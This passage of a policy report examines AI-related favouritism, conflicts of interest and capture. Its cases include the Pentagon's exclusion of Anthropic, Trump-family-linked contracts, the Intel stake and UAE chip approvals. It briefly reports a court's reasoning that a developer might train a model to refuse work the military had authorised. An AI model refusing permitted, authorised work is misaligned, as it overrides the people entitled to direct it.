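Agencies have interests of their own. The Energy Department gains work and influence when the government uses AI for research, while an office that tests models for danger gains from stricter rules. The Commerce Department both promotes American exports and licenses chip sales, which may partly explain why it had not blacklisted Megaspeed.

Many officials also move between government and AI companies:

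- **Into government:** Michael Kratsios came from the data company Scale AI to run the White House science office. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, came from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.
- **Out of government:** Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, went to Anthropic. Paul Nakasone, who had led the National Security Agency, joined OpenAI's board.
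- **In Britain:** The former prime minister Rishi Sunak became an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic, and the former chancellor George Osborne joined OpenAI.

Governments need people who understand AI, and most of those people have worked for a company that builds or funds it. Moves between government and these companies do not always favour faster development, since a safety official who hopes to join Anthropic may gain by being strict.

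Research on patents shows how to detect officials' favours to future employers. In 2018, the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. A similar study of chip licences or model tests would need far more decisions than officials have made so far.

### How Chinese officials earn promotion

In China, the Communist Party committee one level up, not voters, decides which local officials to promote, partly by checking whether they have met their targets. Beijing sets national goals, such as the adoption targets in its AI Plus plan, and provinces and cities turn them into plans of their own. A mayor who may move on within a few years has good reason to fund a project that superiors will notice quickly, such as a data centre or an AI industrial park, and the next mayor will often have to deal with it if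 it fails.

Researchers disagree about how much economic results affect Chinese officials' promotions. Hongbin Li and Li-An Zhou found in 2005 that provincial leaders were more likely to be promoted when their economies grew faster. Victor Shih, Christopher Adolph and Mingxing Liu found in 2012 that growth mattered little in the highest ranks, where political connections mattered more. A 2018 study by Pierre Landry, Xiaobo Lü and Haiyan Duan helps reconcile these findings by showing that performance mattered more for county leaders than for provincial ones. City and county officials also approve many of the projects.

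Competition between mayors can produce too many similar projects. Suppose ten cities each build a data centre for 1 billion yuan. A data centre running at full capacity would earn 2 billion yuan over its life, but the country has only enough customers to fill four. If the ten cities share the customers equally, each earns 0.8 billion yuan and loses 0.2 billion. If only four cities had built, each would have made a profit, but the other six mayors would have had no data centre to show at their next evaluation.

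Reuters reported in July 2025 that many of China's new data centres were using only 20 to 30 percent of their capacity, and that the government planned a national network to sell the surplus. The same month, Xi Jinping asked whether every province had to develop AI, computing power and electric vehicles. China can have idle data centres and a shortage of compute at the same time because many local projects have weaker chips or are too far from customers. These projects add little to the large clusters of advanced chips that frontier training requires.

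Local money has also helped some important companies. The city of Hefei backed CXMT, now China's leading maker of computer memory, and local funds invested in Z.ai. But DeepSeek's money came from a hedge fund. Officials' ambitions therefore probably do more to spread AI and build hardware than to advance the best models.

Chinese officials also have reason to be cautious, because a serious failure to maintain social stability can cancel out their other achievements in an evaluation. That risk encourages them to control what chatbots tell the public, but gives them little reason to slow the training of more capable models. Age limits on promotion offer a way to measure how much ambition matters. If leaders who are too old for another promotion fund noticeably fewer AI projects than younger leaders of similar cities, career incentives probably explain the difference.

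## How do governments favour or punish particular AI companies?

A president who wants share prices to rise, or a mayor who wants a data centre, helps AI companies in general. Officials can also help a particular company by giving it a contract, loan or permit, or hurt it by refusing to do business with it. Each of these powers has a legitimate use, and officials have some discretion in how they use it.

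| Instrument | What a merit-based decision looks like | Where officials have discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Defence contract | The agency states what it needs, invites bids and picks the best value | Writing the requirements, and deciding that urgency or secrecy rules out a competition |
| Public loan or share purchase | The project meets a public need that private lenders won't fund, and similar firms can get similar terms | Which firm to approach, the interest rate and the share price |
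| Permit for a site or power supply | Every applicant meets the same rules and waits in the same queue | Who gets fast treatment, and whether to act against a company that builds first |
| Exclusion from government business | Officials can document misconduct or a danger, and the company can reply beforehand | What counts as a danger, and how far the ban reaches |

American agencies must normally hold an open competition for contracts, and losing bidders can protest. The Pentagon can avoid most of these rules by calling a purchase a prototype. It did so in July 2025, when it offered Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI up to $200 million each. The limit was the same for all four, so the awards showed little sign of favouritism among them. Seven months later, the government tried to exclude one of the four from all government business.

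### What the Pentagon demanded and Anthropic refused

Before the dispute, Anthropic was the only AI company cleared for confidential military use, according to DW. It had passed an 18-month vetting for a Top Secret clearance. Its terms for supplying Claude to the military had always forbidden mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would kill without human control.

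In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, which covered autonomous killing and surveillance. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives Anthropic's reasons. The company believed that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

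Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made "any lawful use" a standard term for all the department's AI contracts on 9 January 2026. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it. He threatened that if the company refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential goods, to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February.

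The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and others had up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. In early March, the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws. CGTN (2026) reports that no American company had ever publicly received this label under those laws, which Congress wrote to protect military systems from sabotage and infiltration.

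### The government's case

The government argues that a supplier should not decide how the military uses its tools within the law. Elected leaders, unlike a company's executives, answer to voters for how the country fights. If every supplier set its own limits, commanders might have to check a different list for each product, perhaps during a battle. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had suggested officials could call the company in real time to request an exception. Anthropic says it never sought to direct military operations.

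Michael has also argued that the restrictions make Claude useless to much of the defence industry. He told CNBC in November that most companies in the military's supply chain develop weapons, so a model they can't use for that purpose is a risk to the supply chain. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces the interview.

These are good reasons to buy from someone else. Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to do so, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. But the reasons don't explain why agencies with no military role also had to stop using Claude. The judge's March opinion, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, gives the example of the National Endowment for the Arts, which could not have used Claude to design its website.

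### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic sued in California over the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and one of the designations. It challenged the other designation in the federal appeals court in Washington, because the designations were made under two laws that send disputes to different courts.

The Californian judge, Rita Lin, suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled against most of them permanently on 27 August. She found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing the company for criticising the government in public, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. In a four-page memo justifying the designation, the Pentagon had counted Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as part of the risk.

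Lin thought the officials' own conduct showed that they did not fear sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to treat Claude as essential to national security days before calling Anthropic a danger. On 4 March, two days after writing the memo, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing a contract. The memo also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. The government did not rebut Anthropic's evidence that the company cannot alter or shut down a model once the military has installed it, or see what the military asks it.

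The Washington court, however, upheld the second designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and might design a model that refused work the Pentagon considered necessary and authorised by contract. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the law concerned what the company does, not why. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

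Much of the disagreement is about future models. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after delivery, but the majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Lin had noted that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. Those tests would probably catch a model that openly refused certain tasks, but they might miss subtler changes. That applies to any developer's models, though, and the government conceded in California that Anthropic's technology was no riskier in itself than its rivals'.

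### How rivals responded, and the position now

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. Sam Altman said the agreement also ruled out domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and OpenAI later made the wording on surveillance more explicit. OpenAI had accepted use for all lawful purposes and tied its limits largely to existing law and policy, while Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the law allowed more. In a leaked memo, Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". He also claimed that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic partly because the company had not supported Trump.

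OpenAI said publicly that the government should not label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Employees of OpenAI and Google, in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington case. So did four technology trade associations, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Competitors could gain from Anthropic's exclusion, but the government could also treat them the same way next.

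The second designation remains in force. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and forbid contractors to use it in Pentagon work, but other federal agencies may use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 10 November, when *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reported that a group aligned with Trump had urged the court to refuse.

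Parts of the government have meanwhile kept working with Anthropic. Lin's August order cites news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, and NASA began using Anthropic's Mythos model in April. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael said the company was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk.

The dispute does not fit the usual pattern of corruption, in which a company enriches an official. Anthropic sued over free speech, fair procedure and procurement law, not over private gain. But a version of the third question still applies, which is whether the government would have acted differently if Anthropic had refused quietly. The Pentagon would probably have stopped buying Claude anyway, because Hegseth's January rule applied to every supplier. The ban on all federal use is much harder to explain without the public quarrel.

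### Loans and contracts for the president's circle

Some companies with ties to the president's family and friends have received large sums from the Pentagon. In late 2025, the Pentagon's Office of Strategic Capital announced its largest loan yet, $620 million to Vulcan Elements, a start-up that makes rare-earth magnets for drones, weapons and data-centre equipment. About three months earlier, 1789 Capital, where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner, had bought a stake in Vulcan.

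ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found that the loan request came from Peter Navarro, a White House adviser and friend of Trump Jr., not from Vulcan or the Pentagon. Pentagon staff were told to move unusually fast. "The call came from the White House," one person involved said, according to a newspaper report republished by Formosa Deportiva. Trump Jr.'s spokesman, the Pentagon and Vulcan all say that Trump Jr. played no part and the company received no political favours.

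ProPublica describes a request from more senior officials, not a competition that Vulcan won against other magnet makers. Public lenders can lend to every sound applicant without holding a competition, but then other magnet makers should be able to get similar terms. Favourable terms are valuable on a loan this large. If the government charged three percentage points less than a private lender, for example, Vulcan would save $18.6 million in interest in one year on the full amount.

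The Pentagon had a reason to support American magnet makers, because China dominates the industry and restricted exports in April 2025. That July, before 1789 Capital invested in Vulcan, the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares in a larger producer, MP Materials, and guaranteed it a minimum price. The Pentagon might therefore have helped Vulcan even without the family connection. But the policy doesn't explain why a White House adviser chose this start-up or why staff had to hurry.

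Dell won a contract worth nearly $9 billion in May 2026. Its founder, Michael Dell, is a friend of the president, has donated to him and sits on his council of science advisers. Ethics groups have asked whether his advisory role created a conflict of interest. The company has supplied computers to the US military for decades, so it would have been a strong candidate anyway. The number of rival bids and the evaluators' scores would be better evidence of whether the company was favoured than the friendship or its experience.

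The three questions from the first section give these answers for the four best-known cases:

| Company | Possible private benefit | Favourable decision | Did the tie change the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulcan Elements | 1789 Capital owns a stake | $620 million loan | Possibly: sources describe White House pressure, and those involved deny favouritism |
| Foundation Future Industries, a robotics start-up | Eric Trump is its chief strategy adviser | $24 million Marine Corps contract | Not established |
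| Powerus, a drone maker | Both sons back it | $90 million air force contract | Not established |
| Dell | The president's accounts have bought its shares | Pentagon contract of nearly $9 billion | Not established |

Senator Elizabeth Warren called the Foundation award "corruption in plain sight". Spokespeople for Donald Trump's sons have described them as passive investors. That description doesn't fit Eric Trump well, because he advises Foundation, though advising a company is not the same as lobbying for it.

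A Washington Post analysis in July 2026 found that 15 companies tied to the Trump brothers' investment funds had received at least $3.2 billion in direct federal business since the brothers became involved. SpaceX and the defence company Anduril accounted for 97 percent of it, and ten of the 15 companies already had government business, so the total is weak evidence of favouritism. A better test would compare the growth in these companies' federal income with that of similar firms without a Trump investor. In August, Democratic lawmakers asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate how the department handles contractors whose investors include the president's son.

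### The state as a shareholder in Intel

In August 2025, the US government agreed to buy 9.9 percent of Intel, the American chipmaker, for about $8.9 billion. It would get 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each. Intel's shares closed at $24.80 on the day of the announcement, which made the stake worth about $1.9 billion more than the government had agreed to pay.

About $5.7 billion of the money came from grants that Intel had won but not yet received under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories. The rest came from an existing programme to make secure chips for the Pentagon. Two weeks before the deal, Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign over his past investments in China. Trump dropped the demand after meeting Tan, who kept his job.

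Supporters of the government's stake in Intel say taxpayers should share in the profits of companies they subsidise, and that the country needs an American alternative to TSMC. The government also promised to take no board seat and to vote with Intel's board in most cases. But a company that accepts a grant on published terms should not have to give up shares later because the president objects to its chief executive.

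The stake also gives the government itself a conflict of interest, even if no official profits personally. The Commerce Department, which bought the stake, also licenses exports by Intel's competitors, Nvidia and AMD. Delaying a rival's licence may raise the value of the government's Intel shares. The government has a similar conflict over H200 sales to China, because it takes 25 percent of those sales.

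Chinese state entities have gone further by acquiring "golden shares" in subsidiaries of Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. These small stakes carry special rights, such as a board seat. The American government gave up most of its voting power at Intel, so its influence comes mainly from being Intel's regulator and customer as well as a shareholder.

### Permits as favours

Granting a permit costs a government almost nothing, but the permit can be worth more to a developer than a contract, because a year's delay can cost a data centre hundreds of millions of dollars. In 2025, local opposition blocked or delayed at least 48 American data-centre projects, together worth more than $156 billion, according to the research project Data Center Watch.

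Trump's July 2025 order on data-centre permits speeds up permitting for projects that meet published thresholds, such as $500 million of investment or more than 100 megawatts of new electricity demand. These criteria favour large companies, but apply equally to all of them. The order also lets four cabinet secretaries designate other projects as they choose, which makes favouritism much easier.

Officials can also help a company by not enforcing a rule. In 2024, xAI opened its first large data centre in Memphis in about four months, partly by bringing in gas turbines instead of waiting for a full grid connection. Environmental lawyers counted as many as 35 turbines running without air-pollution permits. The company and county officials said temporary turbines did not need permits, and in July 2025 the county approved 15 permanent ones. The case is evidence that lenient enforcement can speed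 up a frontier developer, but not that any official gained from it.

### Has any of this changed who can train a frontier model?

Judging by public evidence, pressure from the US government has not yet set Anthropic back. Its Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index in November, more than eight months after Trump's order, and investors bought its shares in the largest offering in history. The Pentagon agreement that Anthropic lost was worth up to $200 million over two years, little more than the company earned in a day in the third quarter of 2026. Its whole public-sector business was expected to bring in several hundred million dollars in 2026.

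The indirect losses were larger. More than 100 business customers told Anthropic they were worried about the government's measures, and some cancelled or delayed deals. According to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business, an estimate that no court has confirmed.

Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings could have done far more damage. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the military and supply Anthropic with computing capacity. If they had obeyed the ban literally, Anthropic would have lost most of the computers it needs to train and run Claude. The government's lawyers admitted in March that the announcement had "absolutely no legal effect at all", and Lin then blocked it. A government can therefore stop a developer from training frontier models if it can make suppliers choose between that developer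 and the state, but American law did not let Hegseth do this just by announcing it.

The favours have had little visible effect on frontier AI either. Vulcan makes magnets, Foundation makes robots and Powerus makes drones. SpaceX is the only company in the Post's count known to own a frontier developer, and it had large federal contracts long before the president's sons invested. Intel may one day give developers an alternative to TSMC, but Nvidia still relies on TSMC for its best AI chips.

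The dispute may have had more influence on the limits developers set. Any company negotiating with the Pentagon now knows that a public refusal can cost it business across the government. Defence money could also become more important to developers. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, argues that if investors lose faith in AI, governments may come under pressure to keep the spending going for strategic reasons. Bego acknowledges that this is speculative, but a developer that depended on such support could not afford to refuse the Pentagon as Anthropic did.

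## Did Emirati money for the Trump family's company affect who received advanced chips?

Governments also decide which foreign companies may buy advanced chips. In January 2025, an investment vehicle backed by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Over the next 18 months, the Trump administration made it much easier for Tahnoon's technology companies to get American AI chips. World Liberty and the White House deny any connection between the investment and the companies' access to chips.

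### The companies and their owners

World Liberty sells digital tokens and issues USD1, a stablecoin, which is a digital currency whose issuer tries to keep its price at one dollar by holding a dollar of safe assets for every coin. Trump and his sons launched the company in September 2024 with the property developer Steve Witkoff, now Trump's envoy to the Middle East, and two of Witkoff's sons.

Tahnoon is a brother of the UAE's president. He chairs G42, which builds data centres and AI systems, and MGX, an investment fund that owns shares in several frontier developers. Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, which focuses on competition with China, wrote in a letter (2026) that getting the most advanced chips had been G42's top priority for years.

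### Why American officials distrusted G42

G42 built some of its infrastructure with Huawei and worked with the Chinese genetics company BGI. American officials feared that G42's chips might end up in China or serve Chinese developers remotely.

*American National Security for Sale*, a June 2026 report by Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, includes a more serious claim, that G42 supplied American technology that improved Chinese missiles. The evidence is thin. The claim rests on a Financial Times article about unpublished intelligence, and the article's headline refers to "UAE technology", not American technology. The senators also cite no case of chips reaching China under the Trump administration's approvals.

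President Biden's administration pressed G42 to drop Chinese suppliers but did not cut the company off. In April 2024 the administration supported Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. Microsoft later said it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE under licences from Biden's officials. American chips were therefore going to the UAE before the Trump family received any money from Tahnoon, but in smaller numbers and mainly under an American company's control.

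### From the investment to the export rule

In the table, "documented" means an official record or a company involved confirms the event. "Reported" means journalists relied on unnamed sources or on documents the public cannot see.

| Date | Event | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 16 January 2025 | Aryam Investment 1 agrees to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million | Sale documented, Tahnoon's backing reported |
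| January 2025 | $187 million goes to Trump family entities and at least $31 million is due to Witkoff entities | Reported |
| 31 March 2025 | The US government clears G42's investment in the chip designer Cerebras | Documented |
| 1 May 2025 | World Liberty announces that MGX will use USD1 to invest $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange | Documented |
| 13 May 2025 | The Commerce Department drops Biden's planned limits on chip exports to most countries | Documented |
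| 15 May 2025 | The two presidents unveil a huge AI campus in Abu Dhabi | Documented |
| May 2025 | The governments discuss up to 500,000 chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 | Reported |
| 19 November 2025 | The Commerce Department authorises up to 35,000 Blackwell chips for G42 | Documented |
| 10 July 2026 | The Commerce Department lets G42 buy advanced chips without a licence and promises MGX favourable treatment | Documented |
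| Whole period | The payments influenced the decisions | Alleged and denied |

The Wall Street Journal revealed the purchase a year after it happened. Bloomberg News' *Abu Dhabi royal bought stake in Trump’s Crypto venture, WSJ reports* (2026) says that Eric Trump signed for the family and that the payments to the two families came from a first instalment of $250 million. A World Liberty spokesperson confirmed the transaction to Fortune (2026).

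Senate Banking Democrats, citing press reports, say Witkoff had met Tahnoon in the UAE in December 2024, about a week before the Aryam companies were set up. After the purchase, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, and its general counsel joined World Liberty's board. Another G42 executive became World Liberty's chief strategic adviser while keeping his or her job at G42. G42 wanted the US government's permission to buy chips while its executives were helping to run a company that the president partly owned.

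The Binance deal benefited World Liberty differently, because a stablecoin's issuer keeps the interest on its reserves. Bloomberg estimated in July 2025 that $2 billion in reserves at 4 percent interest would earn $80 million a year for as long as Binance held the coins, with about $30 million of that going to the Trump family.

Cerebras designs accelerators that compete with Nvidia's. A committee of agencies under the Treasury had been reviewing G42's investment in Cerebras since 2024, and the review had delayed the company's plan to sell shares to the public. The committee approved the investment about ten weeks after the World Liberty purchase, but its review was already well under way before the purchase.

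The figure of 500,000 chips a year is less certain than Senate Banking Democrats suggest. They write that the US announced it, but their source is a Reuters article that cites unnamed people. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) does confirm a framework between the two governments, a planned 5-gigawatt campus and G42's leading role in building it. Under the reported terms, American companies operating in the UAE would get four-fifths of the chips.

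### What the July 2026 rule changed

The Commerce Department published the new terms in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). They differ for each group of buyers:

| Buyer | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | No licence needed |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | No licence needed |
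| MGX | Licence needed, but the department "intends to favorably review" applications |
| Other companies in the UAE | Licence needed, unless the department adds them to the list |

G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by the April deadline or apply to keep their status. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* points out that some press reports exaggerated by describing chips as licence-free for the whole country.

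Anthropic is the only leading American developer not on the list. Its chief executive had opposed large AI data centres in the Gulf, so it may not have asked to be included. It can still rent computing capacity from Amazon or Google, which are both on the list.

Tahnoon chairs or controls every Emirati company that the rule names. Warren (2026), in *Senator Warren Statement on Trump Administration's Removing Export Controls*, objected that the department was rewarding the royal who had bought a stake in the president's business. But G42 is also the UAE's main AI company and OpenAI's partner there, so it would probably have been at the top of any such list.

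### The strategic case for selling to the UAE

The Commerce Department justifies the rule by citing the UAE's investment in the United States, its own system of export controls, and its "key role" in Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against Iran in 2026. The alliance predates World Liberty's deal with Tahnoon. The Biden administration named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024.

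American developers also need electricity, and the UAE can supply it. State-owned companies there plan power stations, transmission lines and much of the demand together, while projects in the United States may wait years for a grid connection. One Emirati project, due in 2027, will combine solar panels with batteries to deliver 1 gigawatt around the clock, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). But the UAE's speed advantage may be modest, since Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated that building a data centre takes only two months less there than in the United States.

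Supporters of the sales add that if the United States refused, the UAE could turn to Huawei, and its data centres would then run on Chinese technology for years. This argument is weaker because Chinese chipmakers are struggling to supply their own country, which limits how many good chips Huawei can export.

Besides China, the main strategic objection to sending the chips to the UAE is its location. In March 2026, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres there, and the next month the Iranian military named the Abu Dhabi project as a target in a video.

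### Did Saudi Arabia get the same treatment?

A buyer did not need a stake in World Liberty to be approved for as many chips as G42. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain on the same day to buy up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund and chaired by the crown prince, is the most similar buyer that did not invest in World Liberty.

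But the Saudis have also paid a member of the Trump family. In 2021, the Public Investment Fund put $2 billion into Affinity Partners, the investment firm of Trump's son-in-law, Jared Kushner. Two Democratic lawmakers estimated that Affinity collected $39 million in Saudi fees in 2025 alone, according to *Trump family took billions from Arab monarchies, and Democrats now want*, an article in the Tehran Times, an Iranian newspaper hostile to both governments. The Trump Organization also licenses its name for property projects in Saudi Arabia. The equal approvals could mean that the payments made no difference, or that both countries had bought goodwill.

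Countries without such ties are a better comparison. By July 2026, the Commerce Department was not enforcing its licence requirement for advanced chips in most of the world, so a typical French company could buy them without a licence. Most Emirati companies still needed one after the new rule. The administration had relaxed controls generally, and buyers could benefit without paying the president's family. But French companies did not have G42's history with Huawei, so the comparison cannot show how strictly the administration would have treated G42 without the World Liberty deal.

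Saudi Arabia did not get the UAE's new status in July 2026. In October, Humain expanded its agreement with Nvidia to cover about 27,000 more chips but still depended on American export approvals, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The UAE's role in the war and the World Liberty investment could each explain the difference.

### Applying the three questions

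The president and his family clearly received a private benefit. Trump's financial disclosure for 2025 shows that his companies received nearly $800 million from World Liberty, which he shares with relatives. More than $250 million of that came from selling stakes in the business, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026). Warren puts his gain from the Emirati purchase at $263 million. The UAE and G42 also clearly received favourable decisions.

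No one has proved that the decisions would have been different without the money. Senate Banking Democrats list ten actions that helped the UAE after the purchase and say these raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. The list is weaker evidence than its length suggests, because the senators looked only for decisions that favoured the UAE. Some of those decisions also helped many others. Dropping Biden's export limits benefited buyers in most countries, and regulators dropped a lawsuit against Binance when they were abandoning lawsuits against cryptocurrency companies generally.

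World Liberty's spokesman, David Wachsman, calls claims that the deal was linked to chip policy "100% false" and says neither Trump nor Witkoff took part in it. Meyer's *Democrats are preparing to probe the Trump family's finances* reports a *60 Minutes* interview on 8 November 2026 in which Trump said that he knew "nothing" about the company and that his sons run the family business. Asked whether foreign investors believed they were buying influence, he replied, "I don't know." Adevărul's *Monarhiile din Golf se tem de anchetele democraților americani* reports that Gulf governments call their dealings legal and transparent and deny seeking influence.

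Even if Trump did not know about the money, it could have influenced other officials who shaped the policy. The New York Times reported in September 2025 that Witkoff had pushed for the UAE to get chips while his family was profiting from dealings with Tahnoon. But the newspaper found no evidence that anyone had explicitly offered one deal in return for the other.

The United States would probably have sold the UAE many more chips under Trump even without Tahnoon's investment. His administration favoured exports, American companies wanted the sites and the power, and the UAE was an ally in a war. The investment is more likely to have affected how many chips G42 could own itself, how strict its security conditions were and how soon it got permission. But the speed of the approval is poor evidence that the money bought influence, since ten months passed between the investment and the approval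 of G42's 35,000 chips.

### The emoluments argument

The US Constitution's foreign emoluments clause bars federal officeholders from accepting any present, payment or title from a foreign state without Congress's consent. Critics like the clause because they don't have to prove that the money changed a decision. Senator Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, raised it in May 2025 when he opened a preliminary inquiry into World Liberty (Blumenthal, 2025).

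To win, a plaintiff would first have to show that the money came from a foreign state. Tahnoon is a senior official and helps manage state funds, but he also invests privately, and the public does not know whose money Aryam used. The plaintiff would also have to show that the payment was an emolument, a term that Trump's lawyers have argued does not cover ordinary business transactions. If Aryam paid far more than the stake was worth, the excess would look more like a gift than an ordinary transaction.

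Courts have never settled these questions. During Trump's first term, several plaintiffs sued over foreign governments' spending at his hotels. The Supreme Court ended two of the cases in January 2021 because he had left office. An appeals court had already rejected a third, brought by Blumenthal and other members of Congress, because they had no right to sue.

On 22 October 2026, a shareholder of Circle, which issues a stablecoin that competes with USD1, sued Trump and World Liberty on Circle's behalf over the Aryam and Binance deals. Circle says it did not start or authorise the lawsuit. A competitor that lost business may have stronger standing to sue than a member of Congress, but the shareholder still has to persuade a court that he can sue for the company.

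### How many chips have arrived?

Neither G42 nor the US government has published a count of the chips delivered to G42. The authorisation for 35,000 chips limits what G42 could buy, and the 500,000 a year is a reported limit for the whole country. The clearest report of installed chips is about a different Abu Dhabi company, Aleria, which had deployed 16,000 Nvidia chips by August 2026, according to CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026).

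The largest project is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster and the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus. G42 is building it, and OpenAI and Oracle are due to operate it. In late October 2026, G42 still expected the first 200 megawatts to start operating that year, but The National reported that it was unclear how far construction had progressed. After the Iranian strikes, the UAE began redesigning the rest of the campus as a network of smaller sites, some underground. This protects the chips but makes them less useful for large training runs, which work best when the chips are close together.

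Humain plans to use 14 megawatts to power about 6,000 Blackwell chips, or 2.3 kilowatts per chip. If Stargate needs roughly the same power per chip, its 200-megawatt first stage could hold about 86,000 chips. G42's 35,000 approved chips would need about 82 megawatts, less than half of that capacity. If the project succeeds, OpenAI will gain more directly from the policy than any other frontier developer, although no public evidence suggests that OpenAI had any part in the World Liberty deal.

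### What could settle the matter?

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, and from January 2027 they will be able to issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over records. While in the minority, they could only request information. In February 2026, for example, Representative Ro Khanna sent World Liberty 16 questions and requested its agreements with Aryam, its ownership records and its communications about the Binance deal, according to The Block's *House launches probe into $500 Million UAE deal*.

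Two days after the election, Blumenthal asked World Liberty and Binance for records by 4 January 2027 and threatened to compel them to comply if they refused. On 18 November, House Oversight Democrats (2026) told Eric Trump to preserve his records on World Liberty, though their letter mentions neither the UAE nor chips. The White House calls the planned investigations a "sham", and its counsel has warned that aggressive oversight could become criminal.

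Four kinds of evidence would do most to show whether the money mattered:

| Evidence | The money probably mattered if | The money probably didn't matter if |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department files on G42 | Political appointees overruled staff who wanted stricter limits | Staff had independently recommended the same terms |
| Messages among Witkoff, Eric Trump, Tahnoon and G42's executives | They discussed chips and the investment together | Officials had settled on the chip policy before they knew of the investment |
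| The full agreement with Aryam | Payments depended on American decisions, or the price was far above other offers | Other investors had offered similar terms |
| MGX's reasons for using USD1 | Rival stablecoins were cheaper or safer for the purpose | USD1 had a real commercial advantage |

Testimony from Witkoff and from the officials who drafted the July 2026 rule would help explain these records. Congress can subpoena World Liberty's documents because the company is American. It has little power to obtain those held by Tahnoon and the Emirati government, and diplomats do not expect Gulf governments to hand over private correspondence. The Trump administration may also withhold its files, and the Justice Department is unlikely to prosecute officials who defy a subpoena, so Congress may have to ask a court to enforce its demands.

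## Can AI companies buy the rules they work under?

A company can seek friendlier rules without enriching officials. It can spend money on elections, lobby, supply the experts whom officials consult, fund research, and argue that regulation would give China the lead in AI. All of this is generally legal, and some of it improves laws.

### How companies influence rules

Regulatory capture requires both industry influence and a policy that harms the public interest, according to *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues. By this definition, a law that companies lobbied for is not capture if it doesn't harm the public interest.

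Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with people from government, universities and think tanks. They showed each expert a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

| Channel | How it works | Interviews naming it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Persuading officials which problems matter and which remedies are realistic | 15 |
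| Advocacy | Private meetings, dinners and lobbying, directly or through trade associations | 13 |
| Academic research | Funding university labs, or giving them computing power they could not afford | 10 |
| Managing information | Withholding facts about models, or publicising only flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Presenting engineers and executives as the only people who understand AI | 7 |
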